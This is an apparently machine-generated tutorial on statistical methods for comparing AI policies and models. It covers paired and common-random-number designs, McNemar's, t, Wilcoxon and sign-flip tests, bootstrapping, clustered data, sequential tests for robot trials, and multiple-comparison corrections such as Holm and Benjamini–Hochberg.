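By the $1-r$ rule, paired runs with a correlation of 0.681 estimate the difference between policies as precisely as about three times as many independent runs. At a correlation of 0.993, matching that precision would take more than 100 times as many independent runs.

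Under the combined objective, basic income lowered the wealth Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change is −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, so only the paired interval excludes zero. For GDP per person, the paired interval is a tenth as wide as the unpaired one but still includes zero.

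Both intervals for inequality come from the same 44 runs, so they have the same point estimate. The wider one is calculated without accounting for which runs shared a seed, so the difference in width shows how much precision an analyst loses by discarding the pairing. A tester who had used 44 different seeds would have got a different estimate as well as a wider interval.

Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, largely determined by the seed, and adding basic income changes the details within that regime. As evidence, the two versions trained on one seed usually differed in GDP by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. But this result comes from one simulator and one modest change to one policy. Two unrelated learning algorithms might respond quite differently to the same seed.

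### Pairing by test question

For language models, the natural pair is two answers to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits a model's score on question $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is one attempt's random deviation from that average. The same questions are often hard for both models, so their $x_i$ are correlated, but their $\epsilon_i$ are uncorrelated because the models generate their answers separately. The covariance of the scores is therefore $\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$, and pairing can remove only the variance due to question difficulty that the models share.

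Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of getting a particular question right. They are equally good at it, yet on half of all attempts one will be right and the other wrong. Asking them the same question doesn't reduce this random variation, so the tester has to average several answers from each.

Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" and illustrates it with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance in this example, from 1/6 to 1/12, but the paper mistakenly reports a fall of only a third, to 1/9. The mistake carries over into the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference, which should be about 727, not 969.

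Miller's model comparisons are fictional, so they can't show how much pairing helps in practice. Wang later supplied data from many tests, in which the variance of the paired difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing it would be about twice as large, so pairing by question typically halves the number of questions needed. This matches Miller's corrected example and supports the recommendation to pair whenever possible.

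Wang also calculated the combined effect of pairing and averaging for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, with averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

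Pairing or averaging alone helps only modestly. In Wang's model of the scores, question difficulty and randomness in the answers each contribute half of the unpaired variance. Pairing removes most of the variance from difficulty and averaging removes most of the variance from randomness, so using only one leaves at least half of the total.

### Sharing the luck of the answers

Two models can also share some of the randomness in their answers. A standard way to draw the next token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave two models the same random number for the same token at the same position. Identical copies of a model then produce identical answers, and similar models often do.

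On multiple-choice questions in computer science, this let the researchers compare two small Llama models with 40% fewer samples. For very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, the saving reached 75%. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero and there was no saving. The method requires that the models share a vocabulary and that the tester can access their token probabilities. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. That seems a little too harsh given these results, but the benefit disappears as models become less alike.

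Sharing random numbers leaves the expected difference between two average scores unchanged, but it can change other measures, such as win rates. Suppose a judge compares two models on a question where the weaker one gives the preferred answer 40% of the time and the stronger one 50%. If their answers are independent, the weaker model wins 20% of the comparisons and the stronger one 30%. If the shared random numbers make the stronger model give the preferred answer whenever the weaker one does, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%.

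The margin is ten points with or without shared random numbers, but with three or more models, sharing them can change the ranking by average win rate. In a comparison by Corvelo Benz and colleagues with GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with its compressed version when the random numbers were independent, but ranked first alone when they were shared. A tester who reports win rates should therefore say whether the models shared random numbers.

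### Why equal seed numbers are not enough

Giving two runs the same seed gives them the same list of random numbers, but they may use the numbers for different things. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a small epidemic simulation. The program takes random numbers in order from a single list. It uses the first to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it uses the second to set the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected.

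Now suppose the tester runs the program again with the same seed, but vaccinates person 1, who escapes infection. The program no longer needs an incubation time, so it uses the second number to decide whether person 2 is infected. This can change whether person 2 falls ill, even though vaccinating person 1 did not affect person 2's risk. Later draws can shift in the same way, so the correlation between the two runs may fall to zero or below even though they share a seed.

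Learned policies can easily cause the same problem. If a driving policy and the simulated traffic take their random numbers from one list, and the policy uses one extra number to break a tie between two routes, a pedestrian can step into the road at a different time.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this drift in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. They compared health programmes in two ways, both with equal seeds. The first used a single list of random numbers, and the second matched every draw to a person, a decision and a time step. The table shows the factor by which matching reduced the number of runs needed for the same standard error.

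| Programme and outcome | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, 10% coverage: maternal deaths | 38-fold |
| The same programme at 90% coverage | 3-fold |
| Circumcision to prevent HIV: infections averted after 5 years | 24-fold |
| The same programme after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same programme after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

Matching helps most when the two scenarios differ in only a few events. At 10% coverage, most mothers have identical histories with and without the programme, so their outcomes cancel. In the HIV simulation, the effects of circumcision eventually reach almost everyone, so few histories still match after 50 years. Pairing should likewise help more when comparing two versions of one policy over a short task than two very different policies over a long one.

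### How to synchronise two runs

1. **Use identical splits.** In each repeat, divide the data into training, validation and test cases once, and give both policies the same division in the same order. Otherwise, the difference includes the luck of who got the easier cases.
2. **Separate the random streams.** Give the environment and the policy their own random-number generators, so that a policy's extra draw can't change the traffic or the weather.
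3. **Match draws to events.** Calculate each environmental draw from the seed and a label for the event, instead of taking the next number on a list.
4. **Change the seed between pairs.** Both policies should share a seed within a pair, but each new pair needs a new one.
5. **Test with a placebo.** Add a change that should have no effect, such as a vaccine that never works, and check that the results stay exactly the same.

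Draws can still shift within a stream, so separate streams alone aren't enough. If all the pedestrians share one stream, an extra pedestrian changes the behaviour of those who come after.

In Sakib's simulated back office, an AI agent handles customer requests with 13 tools, and a tool call sometimes fails. The event label for each possible failure combines the tool, the record it acts on and the number of times the agent has made that request. If two agents look up the same order for the second time, they get the same draw, even if one took three steps to get there and the other took ten. The label leaves out the agent's wording, so rephrasing a request doesn't change the draw. The same draw can still have different consequences, since one agent may already have hit a rate limit.

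Pairing the runs requires deciding which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees a different health worker in each scenario. The patient gets the same random draw in each scenario if the label identifies the appointment, but a new one if it identifies the patient and the worker together. Either choice can be reasonable, but the label shouldn't include anything that the policy affects, such as the number of people infected so far, because the same event would then get different draws again.

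Pairing runs so that they share the environment's randomness doesn't remove the randomness in the policy itself. Sakib calls the environment's share of the variance $\lambda$ and shows that, for two runs of the same policy, a shared environment multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\lambda$. If tool failures cause 30% of the variance, sharing them between the runs reduces the variance of the difference by 30%.

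The value of $\lambda$ also determines how much precision is lost if every pair uses the same seed. $G$ runs with the same failures estimate a policy's average score only as precisely as $G/(1+(G-1)\lambda)$ independent runs. With $\lambda = 0.3$, ten such runs are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

### When pairing backfires

Shared randomness can also make a comparison less precise. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found that common random numbers made the correlation between paired results negative and increased the variance of their difference in a typical inventory model.

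Pairing can also increase the variance of the difference, as a shop's milk order shows. Suppose one rule always stocks 12 cartons and another always stocks 7, while demand varies between 7 and 12. Each extra carton demanded means one fewer unsold carton under the first rule and one more lost sale under the second. If an unsold carton and a lost sale cost the same, the correlation between the two rules' costs is −1, and testing both on the same demand doubles the variance of the difference compared with testing them on independent demand.

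In a simulator, the tester could avoid this by generating separate demand for each rule. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* describes a procedure that first estimates, from pilot runs of both systems, which design has the lowest variance. With a fixed set of records, however, giving each rule its own weeks would leave each with half the data, so sharing all the weeks is never worse, even with a correlation of −1.

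Sharma notes that paired analysis remains valid when the correlation is negative, but gives a wider interval than unpaired analysis. The unpaired interval would be too narrow in that case.

### Pairing in a replayed log

A log with partial outcomes allows only partial pairing, because two policies that choose differently can't both match the same record. In the earlier random log of two million visits and 20 articles, replay keeps about 100,000 visits for each policy. If two fixed policies agree on 80% of visits, about 80,000 of the kept visits are the same for both. On those visits, both policies chose the same article and are scored on the same outcome, so the results cancel in the difference between the policies.

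The difference therefore depends on the other 20,000 or so visits that each policy keeps, with no visitor in both groups. If click rates are similar throughout, the variance of the difference is about a fifth of what it would be with two separate logs of the same size. If two policies never agree, replaying the same log for both reduces the variance by almost nothing.

The tester should pair results by log record, not by their position in each policy's list of kept visits, because the hundredth visit kept for one policy usually comes from a different visitor than the hundredth kept for the other. If the policies learn during replay, their histories differ as soon as one keeps a visit that the other discards. Each pair then has to consist of two whole replays, one per policy, with both learners starting from the same portion of the log.

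## Which significance test fits which comparison?

The p-value for a difference between two policies depends on the number of independent observations, which is often smaller than the number of scores. The unit to count is whatever the tester sampled independently from the population that the conclusion is about.

| Comparison | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| Two fixed policies on unrelated requests | Request |
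| Two fixed policies, with several requests from each customer | Customer |
| Two learners replayed on a log | Whole replay, each on its own part of the log |
| Two training methods | Training run |
| Two training methods across many kinds of task | Dataset |

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the choice of test with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells needs to know which finished classifier is better, so it can compare the classifiers' errors on test cases. If the product is an email program whose junk filter keeps learning, the company needs to know which learning algorithm is better, so it also has to compare results across training runs.

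### Right-or-wrong decisions

McNemar's test compares two fixed policies on the same cases when each decision is either right or wrong. It ignores the cases where both are right or both are wrong. Policies A and B disagree in this sense on 80 of the company's 1,000 support requests, with only A right on 50 and only B right on 30. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 80 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 in either direction:

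$$p = 2\sum_{k=50}^{80}\binom{80}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{80} \approx 0.03$$

Dietterich gives an approximate version that is easy to work out by hand. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, the statistic is

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-1)^2}{80} \approx 4.5$$

and the result is significant at the 0.05 level if this exceeds 3.84. A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of requests gives a p-value of about 0.23 for the same data, so a tester who used it would miss the evidence that A is more accurate.

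The same test can compare a policy with a trivial baseline, such as one that always answers. This baseline is right on 800 requests. Policy A correctly passes to a human 60 requests that the baseline gets wrong, but needlessly passes on 20 that the baseline gets right.

| Comparison | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 30 | 0.03 |
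| A against always answering | 60 | 20 | 0.00001 |
| B against always answering | 80 | 60 | 0.11 |

A leads B by 20 requests, and B leads the baseline by 20, but only the first lead is significant. A and B differ on 80 requests, while B and the baseline differ on 140, and a lead of 20 is more likely to arise by chance in 140 coin tosses than in 80. The accuracies alone (84%, 82% and 80%) don't show this, so a paper that compares two policies should report how many requests each policy got right that the other got wrong.

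*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for agents that carry out computer tasks while watching first-person video. In one comparison, the user changed the request either while the agent was still working or after it had finished. Of 98 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 26 only when the change came early and 6 only when it came late, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0005. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the counts were 10 and 2, giving a p-value of about 0.04.

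The counts can also show differences in behaviour between conditions with nearly equal scores. Qwen3.5-27b completed 83 of 200 tasks when it saw the whole video in advance and 82 when it received the video while working. It completed 27 tasks only in the first condition and 26 only in the second. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of those 53 differences are probably due to variation between runs.

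The number of matched pairs a comparison needs depends on how often the two policies disagree. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates that detecting a 20-point difference between two robot policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials, assuming that in 30% of pairs exactly one policy succeeds. The 30% is a guess, because papers in the field don't report that figure. Papers that state how many trials they ran per condition most often report ten.

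### Scores with more than two values

McNemar's test counts every mistake equally, so it can't compare costs, rewards or average scores per run. Four common tests compare these using the difference $d_i$ within each pair. All four assume that the pairs are independent.

| Test | Method | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Divides the average difference by its standard error | The differences are roughly normal, or there are many of them |
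| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Ranks the differences by size, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses | With no real effect, the differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Recalculates the average with every combination of plus and minus signs | The same symmetry |
| Paired bootstrap | Draws new samples of pairs from the observed ones and recalculates the average each time | The sample is large enough to stand in for the population |

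The t-test's statistic for $n$ pairs is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences. Its p-value comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating $s_d$ from a small sample.

There are enough support requests for the t-test. Suppose again that a needless handover has a loss of 1 unit and a missed one a loss of 5. Of the 50 requests where only A was right, suppose 40 needed an answer and 10 needed a human. Suppose all 30 where only B was right needed a human. B's total loss is then 60 units lower, or 0.06 per request, with a standard error of 0.032. That gives $t = 1.86$ and a p-value of about 0.06. A's lead in accuracy is significant, but B's lead in loss, which matters more to the company, falls just short of significance. The few requests with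 a loss of 5 units make total loss a noisier measure than accuracy.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the paired t-test for comparing two methods across datasets. The t-test averages the differences across datasets, even though a two-point gain may not mean the same on one dataset as on another. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the t-test also needs the differences to be close to normally distributed, and departures from normality are hard to detect in a small sample.

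Demšar works through an example with two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The tuned version did better on ten, worse on two and the same on two. The smallest differences get the lowest ranks, ties share their ranks, and the ranks of the two zero differences go half to each side. The gains add up to 93 and the losses to 12. With 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level, so the tuned version wins. (A paired t-test on the same differences gives a p-value of about 0.014, so here the choice of test makes no difference.)

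The choice of test can matter a great deal when one difference is extreme. Suppose a new policy gains about 1 point on each of six datasets and 20 points on a seventh. The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests both give a p-value of 0.016, because all seven differences are gains. The t-test gives about 0.22, because the gain of 20 raises the standard deviation more than it raises the average. If the seventh gain had also been about 1 point, the t-test would have given a far smaller p-value, so the larger gain makes the evidence for the new policy look weaker.

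The bootstrap is the most flexible of the four because it can handle scores that aren't simple averages, such as the self-normalised estimate from a log or the tenth percentile of a set of runs. For a log, the tester draws whole records with replacement, recalculates both policies' estimates from the same drawn records, takes the difference, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If a handful of records carry most of the importance weight, the interval can be far too narrow, because resampling can't produce rare, heavily weighted records that the log lacks.

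### The smallest p-value a few pairs can give

The number of pairs sets a minimum for the sign-flip test's two-sided p-value. Three pairs have $2^3 = 8$ combinations of signs. Even if the new policy wins all three, two of the eight combinations (all wins and all losses) are at least as extreme as the result, so the p-value can't fall below $2/8 = 0.25$, however large the wins are. The minimum is 0.0625 with five pairs, 0.031 with six and 0.016 with seven. The exact Wilcoxon test has the same minimum, so neither two-sided test can reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six pairs.

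The t-test has no minimum p-value, because it also uses the sizes of the differences. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a language model to handle long texts, using three shared seeds. The new method scored 1.74, 1.45 and 1.81 points higher. The average difference is 1.67 and the standard error is 0.11, so $t = 15.1$, which gives a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. A sign-flip test on the same three differences gives a p-value of 0.25.

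The p-values of 0.004 and 0.25 differ only because the first assumes that the differences are normal, which three numbers can't confirm. The result is still believable for these seeds and this benchmark, because the new method's worst score was 1.45 points above the old method's best, while changing the seed moved the old method's score by at most 0.31. These raw scores are better evidence than the p-value of 0.004, which would deserve much less trust if the two methods had scored closer together.

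*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact sign-flip test with seven shared seeds to compare methods for learning tasks in sequence. Many of its p-values are exactly 0.016, the lowest possible with seven pairs. The paper also reports bootstrap intervals, which sometimes lead to different conclusions than the p-values. On one set of tasks, the interval for the difference in forgetting between the paper's method and an older one ran from −0.18 to −0.02, which excludes zero, but the exact p-value was 0.125.

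A bootstrap interval can exclude zero when the sign-flip test finds no significant difference, for example if four of seven seeds favour the same method and the other three are tied. Tied pairs don't affect the sign-flip test, so its smallest possible p-value is that for four pairs, $2/16 = 0.125$. But a bootstrap sample of seven pairs will contain at least one of the four untied pairs 99.7% of the time, so its average is almost never zero. The problem is worse with only three pairs. Even if there is no real difference, all three will favour the same method a quarter of the time, and the bootstrap interval will then always exclude zero.

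Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often the unpaired versions of these tests give false alarms. They repeatedly drew two groups of scores with the same true centre. Some draws came from distributions with one peak, two peaks or a long tail, and others came from 192 real training runs of each of two algorithms.

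The bootstrap raised far too many false alarms with fewer than about 40 runs per group, and the recommended minimum is 50. The Mann-Whitney test, a rank test for unpaired scores, did badly when the two distributions had different shapes. If only one had a long tail, false alarms became more frequent as runs were added. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, was the most reliable, but its false-alarm rate still reached about 10%, twice the intended level, when a distribution had a long tail. The recommendation is to use it with a stricter cut-off, such as 0.01. For two normal distributions with averages one standard deviation apart, it detected the difference 27% of the time with five runs per group, 55% with ten and 86% with 20.

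They also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group, which seems to count against the sign-flip test. Their warning probably stems from how their program treated ties. With three runs per group, the six runs can be divided in 20 ways, and the most extreme division has a mirror image, so an exact p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. The Mann-Whitney test has the same floor and never found a difference with three runs per group, but their permutation test did. An exact test that counts the observed arrangement among the extreme ones doesn't raise too many false alarms in small samples if its assumptions hold, but it can't detect much.

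### Repeats that add no new cases

If policies A and B each repeat their own decisions exactly in every run, scoring them ten times on the company's 1,000 requests turns 50 disagreements in favour of A and 30 in favour of B into 500 and 300. McNemar's test on these totals would give a p-value below one in a hundred billion, though the nine repeat runs add no information. If the policies do vary between runs, the tester should average the scores for each request first and then test the 1,000 averages.

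Repeatedly splitting one dataset into training and test parts causes a less obvious version of the same error. Suppose a researcher makes 30 random splits, each time training two methods on two-thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. The training sets share many cases, as do many of the test sets, so an unusual group of cases can favour the same method in many splits. A paired t-test on the 30 differences between the methods assumes that those differences are independent, and so produces false positives. Dietterich found so many in his simulations that he concluded this test "should never be used".

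A correction that Demšar credits to Nadeau and Bengio keeps the t-test but increases the standard error. Suppose the differences from any two splits have a correlation of $\rho$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The average over $J$ splits then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The spread between splits, $s^2$, estimates only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, because whatever the splits have in common moves them all together and doesn't show up as spread. Substituting this gives

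$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The correction assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of the data held out for testing. With $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ test cases, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ becomes $n_2/n_1$, so the corrected standard error is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}}$$

With 30 splits and a third of the data held out in each, $n_2/n_1$ is one-half. The correction raises the term under the square root from $1/30$ to $16/30$, so the standard error is four times as large. If the new method is ahead by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between splits, the ordinary t-test gives $t = 2.7$ and a p-value of 0.01, while the corrected test gives $t = 0.68$ and a p-value of 0.5.

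More splits hardly help, since $n_2/n_1$ doesn't depend on the number of splits. Holding out less data makes the correction smaller, but the smaller test sets also make each difference noisier. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) lists 15 splits with a tenth held out as the recommended setting. The correction then increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.6. The assumed value of $\rho$ is only a rule of thumb, because the true correlation can't be worked out from a single dataset.

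Dietterich proposed a different remedy, the 5×2 cross-validated t-test. The researcher divides the data in half five times and each time trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other. This measures the effect of changing the training set, which McNemar's test on a single split can't do. However, it requires ten training runs per method. In his experiments it was only slightly more powerful than McNemar's test, which he recommends when it is practical to train each method only once. Demšar notes that later researchers who studied whether such results replicate were dissatisfied with the 5×2 test and preferred the corrected t-test.

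A comparison across several separate datasets needs no correction for overlap between splits, because the overlap doesn't bias the score for each dataset. Demšar points out that the splits then serve only to make each score reliable, and the test uses one difference in score per dataset. The sample size is the number of datasets, which may be as low as five.

### Cases that come in groups

The 1,000 support requests might come from only 200 customers, with five each. A customer who writes in an unusual way may confuse policy B every time, so five failures from that customer tell the company less than five failures from different people. With $m$ cases in each group and a correlation of $r$ between the differences within a group, the variance of the average difference is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

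$$1 + (m-1)r$$

If $r = 0.3$, the factor is 2.2, and the standard error of A's two-point lead rises from 0.9 points to 1.3. The p-value rises from about 0.03 to about 0.13, so the lead is no longer significant, even though the company's requests and scores are the same.

The simplest solution is to average the differences for each customer and run a paired t-test or sign-flip test on the 200 averages. This gives every customer equal weight, so the answer can change if some customers write much more often than others. Another solution is to bootstrap by customer, including all of a customer's requests each time that customer is drawn. Chen and colleagues do this with video recordings, because several tasks can come from the same recording. Either way, the number of groups limits the evidence. For example, the sign-flip test has only six pairs if a thousand requests come from six customers.

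If a researcher wants to know how a robot policy handles unfamiliar objects, a hundred attempts to pick up one mug only show how it does with that mug. Abuelsamen therefore treats the object, rather than the attempt, as the unit of analysis, and calculates that estimating the success rate on new objects to within ten percentage points takes about 93 objects. Of 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

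### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers would like to stop once one policy is clearly better. Stopping this way makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because each look at the data is another chance of getting a significant result by luck. If two policies are equally good and researchers test at the 0.05 level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

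Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level, even if the tester looks after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed one called N-SCORE for comparing a new robot policy with an old one:

1. Score every trial from 0 to 1, and start with an evidence total of $X = 1$.
2. Choose a stake $\xi$ between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier trials.
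3. Run both policies once. If the new one scores $r_1$ and the old one $r_0$, multiply $X$ by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$.
4. Stop and declare the new policy better if $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Otherwise return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

With a constant stake of 0.5 and trials that either succeed or fail, a win for the new policy multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring it to about 25.6, so the test can stop. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. (The main theorem in the paper words this as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. That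 is the familiar misreading of a p-value, and the proof doesn't support it.)

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to data from an earlier study that compared a robot policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained on a single task. That study planned 2,000 simulated trials and 500 real ones. When trials were scored as success or failure, STEP, a 2025 sequential test for such outcomes, would have stopped after 1,280 simulated trials and 376 real ones. When policies got partial credit for completing some of a task's steps, N-SCORE would have needed 598 simulated trials and 286 real ones. In one real task, cutting an apple, no test could distinguish the policies by success or failure after 50 trials of each, but they could be distinguished with partial credit after 29.

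Most of the extra saving comes from the finer score rather than the newer test. STEP was faster than N-SCORE when trials were scored as success or failure, and an older general-purpose method did slightly better than N-SCORE on the real trials with partial credit. Partial credit also measures something different from the success rate, since a policy can get further through a task on average and still finish it less often. A company that needs finished tasks should check the success rate too.

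N-SCORE assumes independent trials, so it can be invalid if the gripper wears out or the operator gets better at setting up the objects during the test. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the difference, because the test is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the winner's lead. Instead of an ordinary confidence interval, Abuelsamen recommends reporting a confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid however often the tester checks the results.

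### How large the difference is

A p-value doesn't measure how much better a policy is. With enough requests, even a lead of a tenth of a point would be significant, so the company should also report the size of the difference with an interval. A leads B by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.7. If the company needs a gain of at least 1 point to justify switching, it can't yet be sure of getting one, even though the result is significant, because the interval includes smaller gains.

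An equivalence test can show that two policies are about equally good, which is useful when, for instance, one costs less to run. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter, then declares the policies equivalent at the 0.05 level if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. The 90% interval for A's lead is about 0.5 to 3.5 points. A and B are therefore equivalent with a margin of 4 points, even though A is significantly more accurate, but the company can't claim equivalence with a margin of 3 points.

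Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A is better, which many readers wrongly think a p-value gives. It needs a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the test. If every possible value for A's share of the disagreements was equally plausible beforehand, the 50 to 30 split gives about a 99% chance that A is more accurate than B. A similar calculation gives about an 87% chance that A leads by more than 1 point. A company whose last ten new policies were all no better than the old ones should use a more sceptical prior, which would give lower probabilities.

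Bayesian methods don't make up for a lack of data. Abuelsamen describes an example from another guide to robot testing, in which two policies had 20 trials each and their success rates differed by 18 points. Even so, there was a more than 10% chance that the lower-scoring policy was the better one.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two policies are equal. B's lead over the baseline of always answering had a p-value of 0.11 and a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so B could be slightly worse than the baseline or more than four points better. A beat the baseline significantly and B didn't, but this doesn't prove that A is better than B, because two policies with almost the same score can easily have p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. Only a direct comparison of A and B can test that. If B's true lead over the baseline is 2 points and the two keep disagreeing on 14% of requests,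 the company would need about 2,700 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

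## What happens when many policies are tried on the same data?

A company usually compares more than two policies. It may train 20 versions of its support policy, score them all on the same 1,000 requests and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose none of the 20 is really better than the existing system, and the company tests each one for an improvement at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

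The winner's score will also be too high. If the 20 policies are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score is expected to be about 1.9 points above the true value. The expected excess rises to about 2.5 points with 100 policies and 3.2 with 1,000. Each score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces bias because a policy is more likely to come first when chance has raised its score.

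Candidates tested on the same cases usually have correlated scores, and luck that they all share can't affect which one wins. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the winner's expected advantage from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.5$, it falls from 1.9 points to 1.3, and if the test results have the same correlation, the chance of a false success falls from 64% to about 34%. But similar candidates tend to differ less in true quality, so 1.3 points of luck can still decide the ranking.

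Policy A's lead over policy B had a p-value of 0.03, calculated as if nobody had picked A for its score. If A was the best of 20 versions that the company compared with B, a simple correction multiplies the p-value by 20, giving 0.6, far above 0.05.

### Fresh test cases and fixed lists

The simplest remedy is to choose the best policy on one set of cases and score it once on another. An ordinary significance test is then valid, because the test cases played no part in the choice. If half of the cases are held back for the test, the standard error of the final score is about 40% higher than it would be with all of them. If the chosen policy disappoints and the company tries the runner-up on the same test cases, it is now using those cases to choose a policy.

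Another precaution is to fix the list of candidate policies in advance. This establishes the number of tests, so nobody can try 200 policies and report a correction for five, but the results still need to be corrected for that number. The drawback is that developers need new data to test any idea the results suggest.

The list needs precise wording. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a correction in advance, but the registration did not make clear whether one hypothesis counted as a single test or as one test per dataset. The original analysis code also omitted the correction. Adding it later changed none of the registered verdicts, but the ambiguity could have determined a result if the p-values had been closer to the cut-off.

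### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, $m$. It works however the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one false success can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds at least as many improvements. The tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the $k$-th with a cut-off of $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, and stops at the first one above its cut-off (*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, 2026). To see why this is safe, suppose $h$ of the policies are no better than the baseline. When the procedure makes its first false claim, all $h$ are still on the list, so the cut-off is at most $\alpha/h$. The chance that any of the $h$ p-values is that low is at most $h \times \alpha/h = \alpha$.

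The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false successes among the policies declared better. It finds the highest p-value that is no greater than $k\alpha/m$, where $k$ is its rank, and accepts that policy and every policy with a lower p-value. Here are the cut-offs for five invented p-values:

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
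|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four policies pass. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

The difference can be large. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applied both corrections to sweeps of 63 tests. On one set of mathematics problems, between 84% and 90% of the tests were significant without correction. Holm's method cut this to between 65% and 84%, while Benjamini–Hochberg left it unchanged.

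Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of mistakes among all the policies selected. This suits a company that is choosing ten policies for further testing and can tolerate an occasional bad one. It is less suitable for a company about to deploy a single policy, because it gives little assurance about any particular one. The guarantee also holds only if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Neither method corrects the winning policy's inflated score.

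### Can correction hide real improvements?

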